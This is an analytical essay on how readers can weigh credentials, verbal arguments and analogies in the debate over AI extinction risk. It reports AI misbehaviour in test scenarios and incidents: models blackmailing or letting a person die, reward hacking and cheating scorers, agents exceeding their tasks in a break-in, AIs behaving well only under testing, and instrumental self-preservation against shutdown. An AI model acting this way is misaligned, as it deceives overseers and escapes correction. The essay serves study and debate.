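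The survey cannot show whether a particular sceptic knows the arguments. A journalist can find out by asking the expert to explain the best case for the view they reject, and it would be worth asking both LeCun and Yudkowsky.

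## How much a credential adds once the argument can be read

Hinton and LeCun both give reasons for their views, so a reader can study those reasons as well as compare their prizes. The reader then has to decide how much their credentials should still count.

In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that a credential should count for very little once the argument can be read. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each merely assert a surprising claim about rocks, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, most of the geologist's advantage disappears. But if one speaker gives a detailed explanation and another makes several leaps of faith, learning that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, hardly narrows the gap in their credibility. Yudkowsky has no degree and so benefits from this principle, but the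 principle itself implies that this is not a reason to reject it.

### Screening off

Yudkowsky claims that argument "screens off" authority. One fact screens off another if the second is informative by itself but not once the first is known. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective. Fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows for certain that the suspect was there, the fingerprints are no further evidence of guilt.

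Expert opinion can work like the fingerprints. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who study those arguments come to believe the claim. Their belief tells an outsider that good arguments probably exist. Someone who already has the arguments no longer needs this clue:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

In words, the claim is exactly as probable given the argument and the expert's belief as it is given the argument alone.

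This equation holds only for a reader who has everything that persuaded the expert and can assess it perfectly. Yudkowsky conceded that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority completely. After thirty years in a field, a specialist may sense that a step in an argument is weak without being able to teach anyone else to see it. Specialists are also more likely to know about evidence against the claim.

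Omitted evidence is especially hard for a lay reader to notice, because an argument can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Someone describing the Hugging Face break-in could alarm people by leaving out how rarely the agents seemed motivated to deceive humans, or reassure them by leaving out that the agents had acknowledged going beyond their tasks. A careful reader could check every line of either account without finding a mistake, and would notice the omission only if they knew the rest of the record.

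### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much an expert's opinion should matter to a reader who makes mistakes. Suppose the reader starts at even odds that an argument is sound, and an expert in the field endorses 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. An endorsement is twice as likely if the argument is sound, so it doubles the odds to two to one.

A reader whose own checks are right 70% of the time decides that the argument is sound. The odds that it is sound are now 7 to 3, or 70%. The expert's endorsement doubles the odds to 14 to 3, or about 82%. For a reader who is right 95% of the time, the endorsement moves the odds from 19 to 1 up to 38 to 1, which raises the probability from 95% to about 97%.

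The same expert rejects 20% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, so a rejection cuts the odds that an argument is sound to a third of what they were. The table shows how confident each reader should be that the argument is sound.

| How often the reader is right | After judging it sound | If the expert endorses it | If the expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 67% | 25% |
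| 70% | 70% | 82% | 44% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Screening off holds strictly only in the last row. Readers in the other rows should double their odds after an endorsement, though a skilled reader already has little doubt left. The expert's rejection matters more than the endorsement here because this expert approves many bad arguments. If the expert endorsed few arguments of any kind, the endorsement would matter more.

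Readers also have to know how reliable their own judgment is. Someone who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will still be 86% confident after the expert disagrees, when only 44% would be justified. This mistake is easy to make because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the reader and the expert make mistakes independently. If the same attractive analogy would fool them both, the expert's endorsement is weaker evidence. The endorsement also has to come from someone other than the author, because authors endorse nearly all their own arguments, good and bad. An author's credential can still change the starting odds. If two-thirds of the arguments from people with a certain credential are sound, the 70% reader can start at 2 to 1 and will also end at 82%. All these figures are about whether the argument is sound, so the conclusion can be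 true even if the argument fails.

Weatherson's paper suggests an objection to the whole approach, because he argues that judgments do not replace the evidence behind them. The calculation assumes that they do, since it treats the reader's verdict like a measurement from an unreliable instrument. Weatherson discusses the philosopher David Christensen's case of someone who correctly deduces a conclusion and is then told that they have taken a drug that impairs logical reasoning. Christensen thinks that this person now has evidence against the conclusion. Weatherson replies that the person still has the premises, which still entail the conclusion.

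On this view, a reader who has found a real flaw in Hinton's argument has better evidence than the verdict of a 70% reader. But an imagined flaw can feel the same as a real one. If the reader says exactly which step fails and why, other people can check. An expert's answer to that objection will usually be more informative than whether the expert endorses the argument overall.

### What a famous name does to expert readers

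In the example, the reader assesses the argument before adding the expert's opinion, but real readers usually see the expert's name first. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects people who are well able to judge the work themselves.

Two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some copies carried only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author, so the name could not have influenced their decision to take part.

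Of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. Only 10% of those who saw Inoua's name recommended acceptance or minor revisions, compared with 59% of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings for whether the data supported the conclusions, which they could check in the paper. The effect was no weaker among more experienced reviewers.

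A reviewer could defend part of this, because Smith's record makes a paper of his more likely to be good, even before anyone reads it. But Smith co-wrote the paper that every reviewer read, so those who marked it down under Inoua's name were marking down a laureate's work. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author spreads to the paper.

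A halo effect can make a reader count a credential twice. Someone who knows that an argument is Hinton's may find each step more convincing because it is his, and then become even more confident in the conclusion because a person of his standing believes it. Reading the argument before learning who wrote it helps, though this is rarely possible with anyone as well known as Hinton.

A name also affects whether people read the argument. Among the researchers who answered the journal's invitation, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 29% when it named Inoua.

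Less striking signs of status may have much less influence. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied only the author's university and country. The team estimated that this changed the average rating by no more than about 0.3 points on a 16-point scale. However, the scientists were answering an online survey with no consequences for anyone, and they read short abstracts at the researchers' request. A university's name is also a much weaker signal than a Nobel prize.

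The evidence closest to AI comes from a computing conference that gave each of 500 papers to four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names. According to *The present and future of peer review*, reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Credentials can therefore sway expert readers, but the effect varies with the credential and the setting.

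### How AI researchers rated arguments about safety

None of those experiments used arguments about AI risk. Gates and Burns (2022) came closer with a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They gave eight readings and talks to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

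Participants' favourite was the opening of Steinhardt's essay series comparing the engineering and philosophy approaches. The least popular was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about existential risk from power-seeking AI, and the second least popular was an essay by the analyst Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. In written comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical pieces by and for people in their own field.

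Credentials could explain this, but the study cannot show that they do. Participants could see who had written each piece. They also received the pieces in a fixed order, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's essays, so his talk may have seemed worse by comparison. Most importantly, the content differed. Carlsmith and Cotra were the most direct about extinction, whereas Steinhardt said little about it in his essays. Participants may have objected to the author, the style or the conclusion. Field's reading experiment has the same limitation, because each of his texts had a different author and message.

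A simple preference for credentials does not explain some of the results. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, ranked in the middle. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second with a talk about interviews with AI researchers, though the participants knew that Gates was running the survey. To separate the effect of the author's name from that of the argument, someone would have to circulate Carlsmith's text under Steinhardt's name, as the finance journal did with Smith and Inoua.

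The request for empirical evidence also affects what an expert's rejection means. *Deference for Bayesians*, an online essay, argues that many experts rely too heavily on published evidence and too little on theory or common sense. A researcher who dismisses Carlsmith's argument may have found a faulty step, or may only mean that no experiment supports it. A reader who already knows that no such experiment exists learns little from the second kind of dismissal. The researcher's standard can still be reasonable, since a field that insists on experiments avoids many attractive mistakes. But the rejection column in the table applies only if the expert has examined the argument, so a journalist should ask whether they have.

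### What a credential is evidence of

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence. He distinguishes this from expertise as social standing, which credentials confer directly. Even real expertise does not guarantee a correct answer. Ballantyne's example is Isaac Newton, an expert on the physics of his day who held many mistaken views.

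A credential is most useful when the person had to practise the relevant task to earn it. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* describes a test of whether health workers could recognise skin damage caused by moisture around a wound. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, the highest rate of any group. Years of experience made no significant difference.

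Credentials are much less useful for ranking people who are all experts. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The specialists rated how well they expected each other to do on factual questions about their own subject, then answered the questions. They largely agreed about who the best experts were, even in workshops where each person had given only a one-minute introduction. They also tended to rate more experienced people higher.

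These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues compared ratings with accuracy before and after a group discussion in each workshop, and none of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. But each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, and nine of the correlations were in the expected direction, so there may be a modest relationship that the workshops were too small to detect. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 experts on the Great Barrier Reef, also found no clear difference in accuracy by title or type of employer. However, experts who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than those who had published none.

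Hinton's Turing Award is strong evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, and a reader who can't follow a technical point about them has good reason to trust him on it. It is much weaker evidence that he is more accurate than a competent researcher who has won nothing. The award matters most when he gives no argument, as with his 10% estimate, because the reader then has nothing else to assess. But such an estimate also requires political forecasting, which the award was not for.

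Now suppose the claim in the worked example is outside the expert's field, and the expert endorses 60% of sound arguments on the subject and 60% of unsound ones. A reader who was 70% confident that the argument is sound should still be 70% confident after the endorsement, however famous the expert is. Satta goes further, arguing that when jurors can tell an expert witness is speaking outside their field, this is some evidence against what the witness claims. That would follow if outsiders endorsed unsound arguments more often than sound ones, perhaps because careful people tend to stay quiet about subjects they have not studied. But Satta's view seems too harsh as a general rule for AI risk, where nobody can stay within one field.

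In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that people with relevant skills and evidence may form opinions in another field more often than most philosophers have allowed, but only if they also know how and to whom to defer. Readers can judge outsiders better by looking for signs of that knowledge. For example, a machine-learning researcher who predicts that an AI system could start a pandemic might name the virologists behind the biological part of the argument and report where they disagree, which would let readers ask them.

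## How to judge a verbal argument or an analogy

Most public arguments about extinction from AI are made in ordinary prose, without equations or experiments, and many are comparisons with evolution, aircraft, companies or children. Readers can test such arguments themselves. A good place to start is a standard that Yudkowsky set out in 2005.

Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* retells a fable about physics students who touch a metal plate beside a hot radiator and find the near side cool and the far side warm. Some students attribute this to air currents and others to patterns in the metal, and none admits to being baffled. The teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. Their explanations sounded scientific, but they would have fitted a warm near side just as well. A student who used the equation for the spread of heat could have calculated the expected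 temperatures and noticed that something was wrong.

Yudkowsky calls an explanation technical if it concentrates probability on a few outcomes, so that most other results would count against it. Using jargon doesn't make an explanation technical, and a plain sentence such as "this shop's prices nearly always end in 51 cents" can qualify.

### A vague theory and a sharp one

Yudkowsky's example is the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts, which can be anything from 0 to 99. The table compares four theories about these digits.

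| Theory | Prediction | Probability of 51 | Probability of 52, then 51, then 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% chance of 51 | 90% | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| Vague | 90% chance of a number in the fifties | 9% | about 1 in 1,400 |
| Ignorant | all numbers equally likely | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| Badly wrong | 90% chance of a number below 10 | 0.1% | roughly 1 in 1 billion |

If the price ends in 51, supporters of both the sharp theory and the vague one can say that their 90% prediction came true. But the vague theory spreads its 90% over ten numbers, so it gave 51 only a 9% chance. A reader who thought the two theories equally likely beforehand should now favour the sharp one by ten to one, a probability of about 91%.

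Making sharp predictions is also risky. If the prices on three visits are 52, 51 and 58, that sequence was about 800 times as probable under the vague theory as under the sharp one. It was even slightly less probable under the sharp theory than it would be with no theory at all.

A sharp theory also usually starts out less probable than a vague one, because there are more sharp theories. A hundred possible theories name a single number, and only ten name a bracket such as the fifties. If a reader thinks a fixed price and one that shifts within a bracket are equally likely, each bracket theory begins ten times as probable as each single-number theory. One price of 51 makes the theory that names 51 as probable as the theory that names the fifties, and a second 51 makes it ten times as probable. A forecaster with one spectacular success therefore deserves less credit if hundreds of people were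 making bold forecasts.

This arithmetic works only if people commit to their predictions in advance. After seeing 57, a supporter of the vague theory may feel that the number fits perfectly, and would have felt the same about 51. But giving each of the ten numbers the full 90% would require 900% in total.

Yudkowsky did not want readers to reject every theory that falls short of his standard. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin argued that the Sun was too young for evolution by natural selection to have happened. The physics of the time allowed about 40 million years, and evolution seemed to need hundreds of millions or more. Darwin's theory made no numerical predictions, but it was right. Kelvin was wrong because physicists did not yet know about the nuclear reactions that power the Sun. Yudkowsky calls theories like Darwin's semitechnical. Their predictions are rough, but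 enough correct ones can establish a theory if no rival does better.

Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to tell a good semitechnical theory from a confused one, and he illustrates one warning sign with a story from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors see nothing, he says it is invisible. When they want to listen for it, he says it is silent, and when they bring flour to throw over it, he says flour passes straight through it. Yudkowsky points out that the man always knows in advance which excuse he will need, so he expects to see exactly what a sceptic expects. An interviewer can therefore ask experts what they expect to observe as well as what they believe.

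### Yudkowsky's later argument by his own standard

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list message about "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky (2005) asked for a confirmed model that puts essentially all of its probability on outcomes in which the AI stays friendly. He wanted a property that someone could prove a self-improving AI would keep. That is a very demanding standard for the claim that an AI is safe, and it is fair to ask how well his claim that AI will kill everyone meets it.

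Yudkowsky and Soares write in their 2025 book that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They are very uncertain about what the AI will want but nearly certain of one outcome for humanity. Those positions are compatible, just as someone can be confident that a particular ticket in a large lottery will lose without knowing which ticket will win. But we know how many tickets a lottery has and that the draw is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable knowledge about the goals that training could produce, and counting arguments are meant to supply it.

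Their prediction is precise about the final outcome, but nobody would be left to check it. It is much vaguer about the systems people can observe now, which could be helpful, erratic or dishonest without contradicting it. By the 2005 standard the argument is semitechnical at best, and any credit it gets has to come from rough predictions about present systems. The opposite view is no more precise. If someone believes that engineers will fix each problem as it appears, almost any series of incidents short of a catastrophe will fit that belief.

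### Four steps for testing an analogy

Much of the book's case rests on an analogy with evolution. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. So "a computer is not an animal" is not by itself an objection to the analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of engineers predicting the stresses in a planned structure by building a model with flowing fluid. They can do this because the equations for twisting forces resemble those for an ideal fluid.

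In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha sets two main conditions for an argument by analogy. The argument must make clear what connects the relevant features in the familiar case, and the new case must not differ in any important way that would break that connection. The first three steps below draw on his account, and the fourth draws on Yudkowsky's standard.

1. Name the source (the familiar case) and the target (the disputed one).
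2. State the cause that produces the result in the source and should also operate in the target.
3. List the differences that affect this cause, and ignore the others.
4. Say what observation would count against the conclusion.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in mice, and someone concludes that it will do the same in people. The drug might work in both by relaxing the muscle in artery walls. The fact that mice have tails is irrelevant to that, but it would matter if the human liver destroyed the drug within minutes, which a blood test could reveal.

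The steps cannot replace knowledge of the subject. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses the philosopher John Norton's view that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on a particular fact about its subject. Even if Norton is right, a reader can use the steps to find out which fact matters and so whom to ask about it.

### The evolution analogy

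In a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent, the method that trains most modern AI, to natural selection, which shaped human beings. Gradient descent measures how far a network's output is from what the trainers want, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error.

The shared cause is that natural selection and AI training both reward results. Any inner motive that happens to produce good results will survive, even if it stops producing them when conditions change. Natural selection gave people an appetite for sweet, fatty food and for sex because those appetites helped their ancestors leave more descendants. People now satisfy the same appetites by eating ice cream and having sex with contraception.

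This is enough to show that training for a goal does not guarantee a system that has the goal, since one real counterexample refutes a guarantee. It cannot show that good results are "vanishingly unlikely", because a single case is weak evidence of how often something happens. Even in this case the failure was partial, since a great many people want children and love them.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, defends the analogy between evolution and AI training through its pessimistic character. He says that evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence inside it. He accepts that evolution differs from gradient descent, but thinks the differences do not affect the lesson he draws. The third step is to check whether they do.

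Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, raises two differences between evolution and AI training. He observes that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise the desire for it, while AI developers can penalise behaviour they dislike when they see it. He also points out that evolution acted on the human learning process, through the genome.

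Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop the point about the genome in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they co-founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent acts on every parameter directly. In their view, evolution is like training a program that then trains a network, so any surprising motives it produces are little evidence about what a direct method would produce. They think gradient descent has more in common with the way a brain learns.

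This difference affects the shared cause, since a finer tool can remove a bad motive that a coarser one would leave in place. But gradient descent usually calculates its adjustments from what the network produces. A network that wants to help people and one that only wants their approval would get the same scores if they gave the same answers throughout training, however many parameters the method can adjust. There may be other reasons to expect training to produce one rather than the other, but direct access to the parameters is not enough to show which it would be.

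*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to animal breeding instead. Like developers, breeders know what they want and can look at the results. They have only coarse control, through the genome, yet they have produced dogs that are mostly friendly to people. This suggests that being able to see and correct faults may matter more than directly controlling every parameter, which favours Pope's first objection over his second. The analogy also has a weakness, because breeders understand dogs far better than dogs understand breeders. A more capable AI system might understand its trainers well enough to show them only what they wanted to see.

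The fourth step is to ask what would count against the evolution analogy. One test is whether it predicts anything else. An answer to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists several parallels. For example, training a model against attacks makes it more robust but generally worse at other tasks, and ordinary bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones when there is no antibiotic. These parallels suggest that the analogy has some content, but they are about robustness, while the book's conclusion is about goals. The relevant evidence would be whether AI systems keep the goals their developers intended when they gain new capabilities or face unfamiliar conditions.

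### The charge that the theory cannot fail

Barnett and colleagues think that this evidence already exists and that it counts against the book. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, often after giving it new tools. Barnett and colleagues say the book's theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone in such situations, but hardly anyone catches one doing so. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and have claimed after each surprise that their theory allowed for it. The charge is that no observation could ever make Yudkowsky's forecasts fail, which is different from saying that his track record is poor.

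Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book, in a passage Barnett and colleagues quote, that developers trained these models repeatedly until they claimed to be friendly, so the claim reveals little about what is going on inside them. This is a sound point about evidence. If a friendly model and a merely compliant one would both produce friendly statements, those statements can't help anyone tell the two apart.

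Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. The comparison fails because we trust the cookies based on long experience with people, almost none of whom poison their coworkers. We have no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, and how such systems would behave is what the two sides disagree about.

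A commentator who signs as S.K. went through the essay point by point and gave a different answer. S.K. argued that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. On this reading, the theory never predicted open plots from today's systems. Yudkowsky's 2005 essay supports S.K. here. He warned that critics can also cheat after the fact by deciding that a theory they dislike "predicted" something foolish, and said they need to show why the theory had to predict it. He recommended getting a theory's predictions from its best advocates, in writing and in advance, and only then letting opponents cross-examine them.

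His advice creates a difficulty for the advocates too. If they say that a weak AI behaves well because it has nothing to gain from rebelling, and that a strong one will behave well until it is sure to win, then good behaviour can never count against their theory. That puts them in the position of the man with the dragon. Some real dangers give no early sign, such as a disease with a long incubation period, but doctors know about incubation from earlier patients. Advocates of the AI theory need some other evidence for their mechanism. They could predict how often models will behave differently when they believe nobody is testing them, and accept a low figure as evidence against the theory.

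The book's online appendix does offer evidence. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour. Examples include models that blackmailed someone or let a person die in test scenarios, a model that regularly cheated at coding, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour, and that the view that AIs are easy to make nice does not. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is all too human, so a theory of "human drives" explains it better.

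Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of several such incidents by 2025 was 90% under the alien-drives theory, 90% under the human-drives theory, and 10% under the easy-to-make-nice theory. The list of incidents then multiplies the odds of alien drives relative to the easy theory by nine, but leaves the odds between alien and human drives unchanged. Both sides are partly right, because they are comparing the alien-drives theory with different rivals.

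Telling those two apart requires behaviour that only one of them makes likely. S.K. suggests an episode in which GPT-4o adopted a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. That would be strange for a person, although people can have strange enthusiasms too. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face does not help much, because agents that cheat to fool a scorer resemble students who cheat in an exam. Barnett and colleagues had also already named such cheating as a plausible risk.

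Human drives might not make AIs much safer either. S.K. remarks that if AIs have the same drives as people, aligning them could be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader commenting on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly said that one human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous.

Other readers there objected to the demand for evidence itself. One called it "silly" to answer a logical argument about future systems by saying there is no empirical evidence. If the claim is that dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems, anyone who insists on seeing it in weaker ones has assumed the claim is false.

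This reply is fair to some sceptics but only partly fair to Barnett and colleagues, who say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence and ask instead for a theory with some evidence behind it. A logical argument can justify confidence in its conclusion only if there is already reason to be confident in its premises. The argument from evolution has premises about what training does to a network's motives, and experiments can support or undermine them.

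### The critics' own analogies

Barnett and colleagues criticise the book for relying on parables, but they use several comparisons themselves.

Barnett and colleagues compare training an AI to bringing up a child, because in both cases learning acts directly on the connections that determine behaviour. They say that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very reliably come to think so too. But the learning differs, because evolution has equipped children's brains to pick up the values of those around them, and an untrained network has no such preparation. Barnett and colleagues' conclusion also goes further than their example, since they say that upbringing predicts how people behave as well as what they value. S.K. objects that people brought up to condemn sex outside marriage often have it anyway. The reward hacking that METR found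 in 2025 looks like the same gap between knowing a rule and keeping it.

The comparison with Microsoft is meant to answer the book's claim that humanity will get only "one try". Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and say that any safety method has to work the first time it matters. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

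The July break-in supports their claim that a middle stage exists, because the agents were capable enough to attack a company but far too weak to threaten humanity. But unlike an AI system, Microsoft cannot copy itself and consists of people who can resign, talk to journalists or go to prison. These differences are a large part of what keeps a powerful company in check. Even if power rises gradually, there will still be a first system that could win, if any ever can. The middle stage helps only if weaker systems have the same faults as that one and show them.

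The book makes this point with dragons. If people tried to enslave young dragons, it would not matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adults would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. They are right, so the dragons can illustrate a claim but not support it. Their own comparison with many generations of people genetically engineered for intelligence has the same limit, because those people do not exist either.

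Barnett and colleagues' comparison with cars and planes is a much better source for an analogy. Manufacturers released these machines, watched them fail and improved them. This worked because people survived the failures and could learn from them, which may not be true of advanced AI. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a plane cannot do. Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument when they drop the analogy and point to the record of AI itself. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, language models became much more obedient to their users because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. This is direct evidence that the method works on systems that people can still correct.

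Ng's best-known contribution is his 2015 comparison of worrying about hostile AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the analogy, both problems depend on conditions too remote for anyone to work on them usefully now. People would have to live on Mars, for example, before it could become overcrowded. The comparison supports giving hostile AI a low priority for now, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

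Ng's Mars comparison does well on the fourth step, because rapid progress towards the precondition would clearly count against it. Since 2015 there has been a great deal of such progress in AI and very little on Mars. The two cases also differed in a relevant way from the beginning, since a Martian population would grow slowly and in plain view, while several companies are trying to build AGI as fast as they can. Ng's recent dismissal of the warnings as science fiction does not depend on AGI being far off, so he can abandon the comparison without changing his mind about extinction.

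### Whether the worry depends on facts about deep learning

Anyone can draw analogies with evolution and child-rearing, which raises the question of how much the case for extinction depends on knowledge of modern AI. Readers argued about this in May 2025 after the blogger Gross (2025) shared a chapter by the novelist George Eliot in a post titled *AI Doomerism in 1879*. Gross was surprised at how well Eliot had anticipated today's fears. Eliot's narrator sees a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He then imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves until they drive humanity "altogether out of the field". His friend Trost answers that machines cannot replace us because they depend on people to build, feed and interpret them.

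The chapter's narrator ends by admitting that nobody really holds his premises, so it is not a straightforward prophecy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the chapter, Small (2020) calls it a "very peculiar piece of writing" and suggests that Eliot was examining how hard it is to imagine the future.

A sceptic whom other readers call Matthew argued that if someone could foresee the core of the worry about AI in 1879, it can't really depend on the technical details of deep learning. He suggested that it might come from a feeling that artificial minds are bad by default.

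One reader replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, yet the Wright brothers still had technical grounds for expecting their aeroplane to fly. The example shows that an old idea can acquire a technical basis later, but not that the idea of AI risk has acquired one. The Wrights had wind tunnel measurements and hundreds of glider flights, and anyone who uses the comparison should say what the equivalent is for AI.

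Matthew replied that he was disputing the claim that extinction is probable. He had never denied that the danger was possible, which takes little evidence to establish. Deep learning is the main source of someone's concern if they would have put the risk at 5% on the reasoning available in 1879 and now put it at 95% because of deep learning, but not if they would already have said 95% in 1879.

Another participant, Garrett Baker, thought this overlooked a distinction between the chance of catastrophe and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives soon. To use invented numbers, suppose someone has always thought that AGI would be 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. If they give AGI a 5% chance of arriving within twenty years, they should put the risk from it in that period at 4%. If progress in deep learning raises the 5% to 60%, the risk rises to 48%. They can reach the higher estimate just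 by watching test scores improve, without learning anything about how neural networks work that makes AGI seem more dangerous.

Matthew replied that someone who always expected AGI eventually has no reason to become more pessimistic just because time has passed. He is right about the total risk over all time, unless AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. It might be, either because deep learning is riskier than other ways of building it, which is how he understood his opponents' argument, or because people would have had less time to prepare.

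Other replies denied that the details matter much. In one analogy, a person who hears that a flood is coming needs to know its direction and the lie of the land, but not the hydrodynamics. One reader said we can learn as much about whether future systems will care about us from the workings of current AI as we can about a modern government from a beetle's neurons. This goes too far, and it is an awkward argument for supporters of the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares make their prediction about AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so what those techniques do matters. Someone also complained of a double standard, because no technical theory of deep learning predicts that the companies' final products will be safe.

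Matthew seems right that few people fear extinction because of a technical discovery about neural networks. Yudkowsky was warning of the danger long before current methods succeeded. But whether a belief that starts from common sense is true can still depend on technical facts. People can tell that the brick one reader mentioned is dangerous without knowing Newton's laws, because they have experience with hard objects, but nobody has that kind of experience with minds more capable than their own.

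Who is qualified to judge therefore depends on which part of the argument is in question. Any careful reader can judge whether something more capable than people could displace them. People who build AI systems know somewhat more than others about when such a system might arrive, at least in the short run. Judging how likely it is to have the wrong goals requires knowing how natural selection and gradient descent each affect motives, and the evolution analogy links the two. An evolutionary biologist can check the claim about selection and a machine-learning researcher can check the claim about gradient descent, so a journalist can ask each of them about that claim without asking for a p(doom).

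## What changes when an argument is put into mathematics

In a 2023 interview on the podcast EconTalk, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people had warned about AI for about twenty years without producing one mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, an online post about the interview, linked to a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly accept that somebody had built one by October of that year. *Where's the foom?* quotes a similar request from Cowen for a refereed paper with a "formal model or calibration" in a leading science journal.

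Some defenders replied that models already existed. They could point to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will then improve, but these don't cover whether it would be hostile. One reply to *Tyler Cowen's challenge* rejected the demand for a model. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built a model, testable against data, of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth would have won a fight. The danger came from inventions such as weapons, which no trend at the time would have revealed. That is a fair point about models, but anyone who predicted a similar threat from every species would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

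A formal model of the whole argument is easy to write down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a version by Joe Carlsmith with six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises are that (1) powerful AI agents become feasible, (2) people have strong incentives to build them, (3) aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, (4) some misaligned agents seek power over people, (5) this grows until humanity has lost all power, and (6) the loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so a reader can multiply the probabilities. A reader who gives each premise 80% gets a 26% risk, and one who gives each 50% gets less than 2%.

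The six inputs are still guesses, even though nobody can dispute the multiplication. The exercise is useful mainly because two people can compare their numbers and see where they disagree. A model is more useful if it derives one of the premises from something simpler, as researchers have tried to do with instrumental convergence.

### From a chess robot to a theorem

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to gain resources without regard for people's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. In 2012 Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means, including self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources, are useful for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

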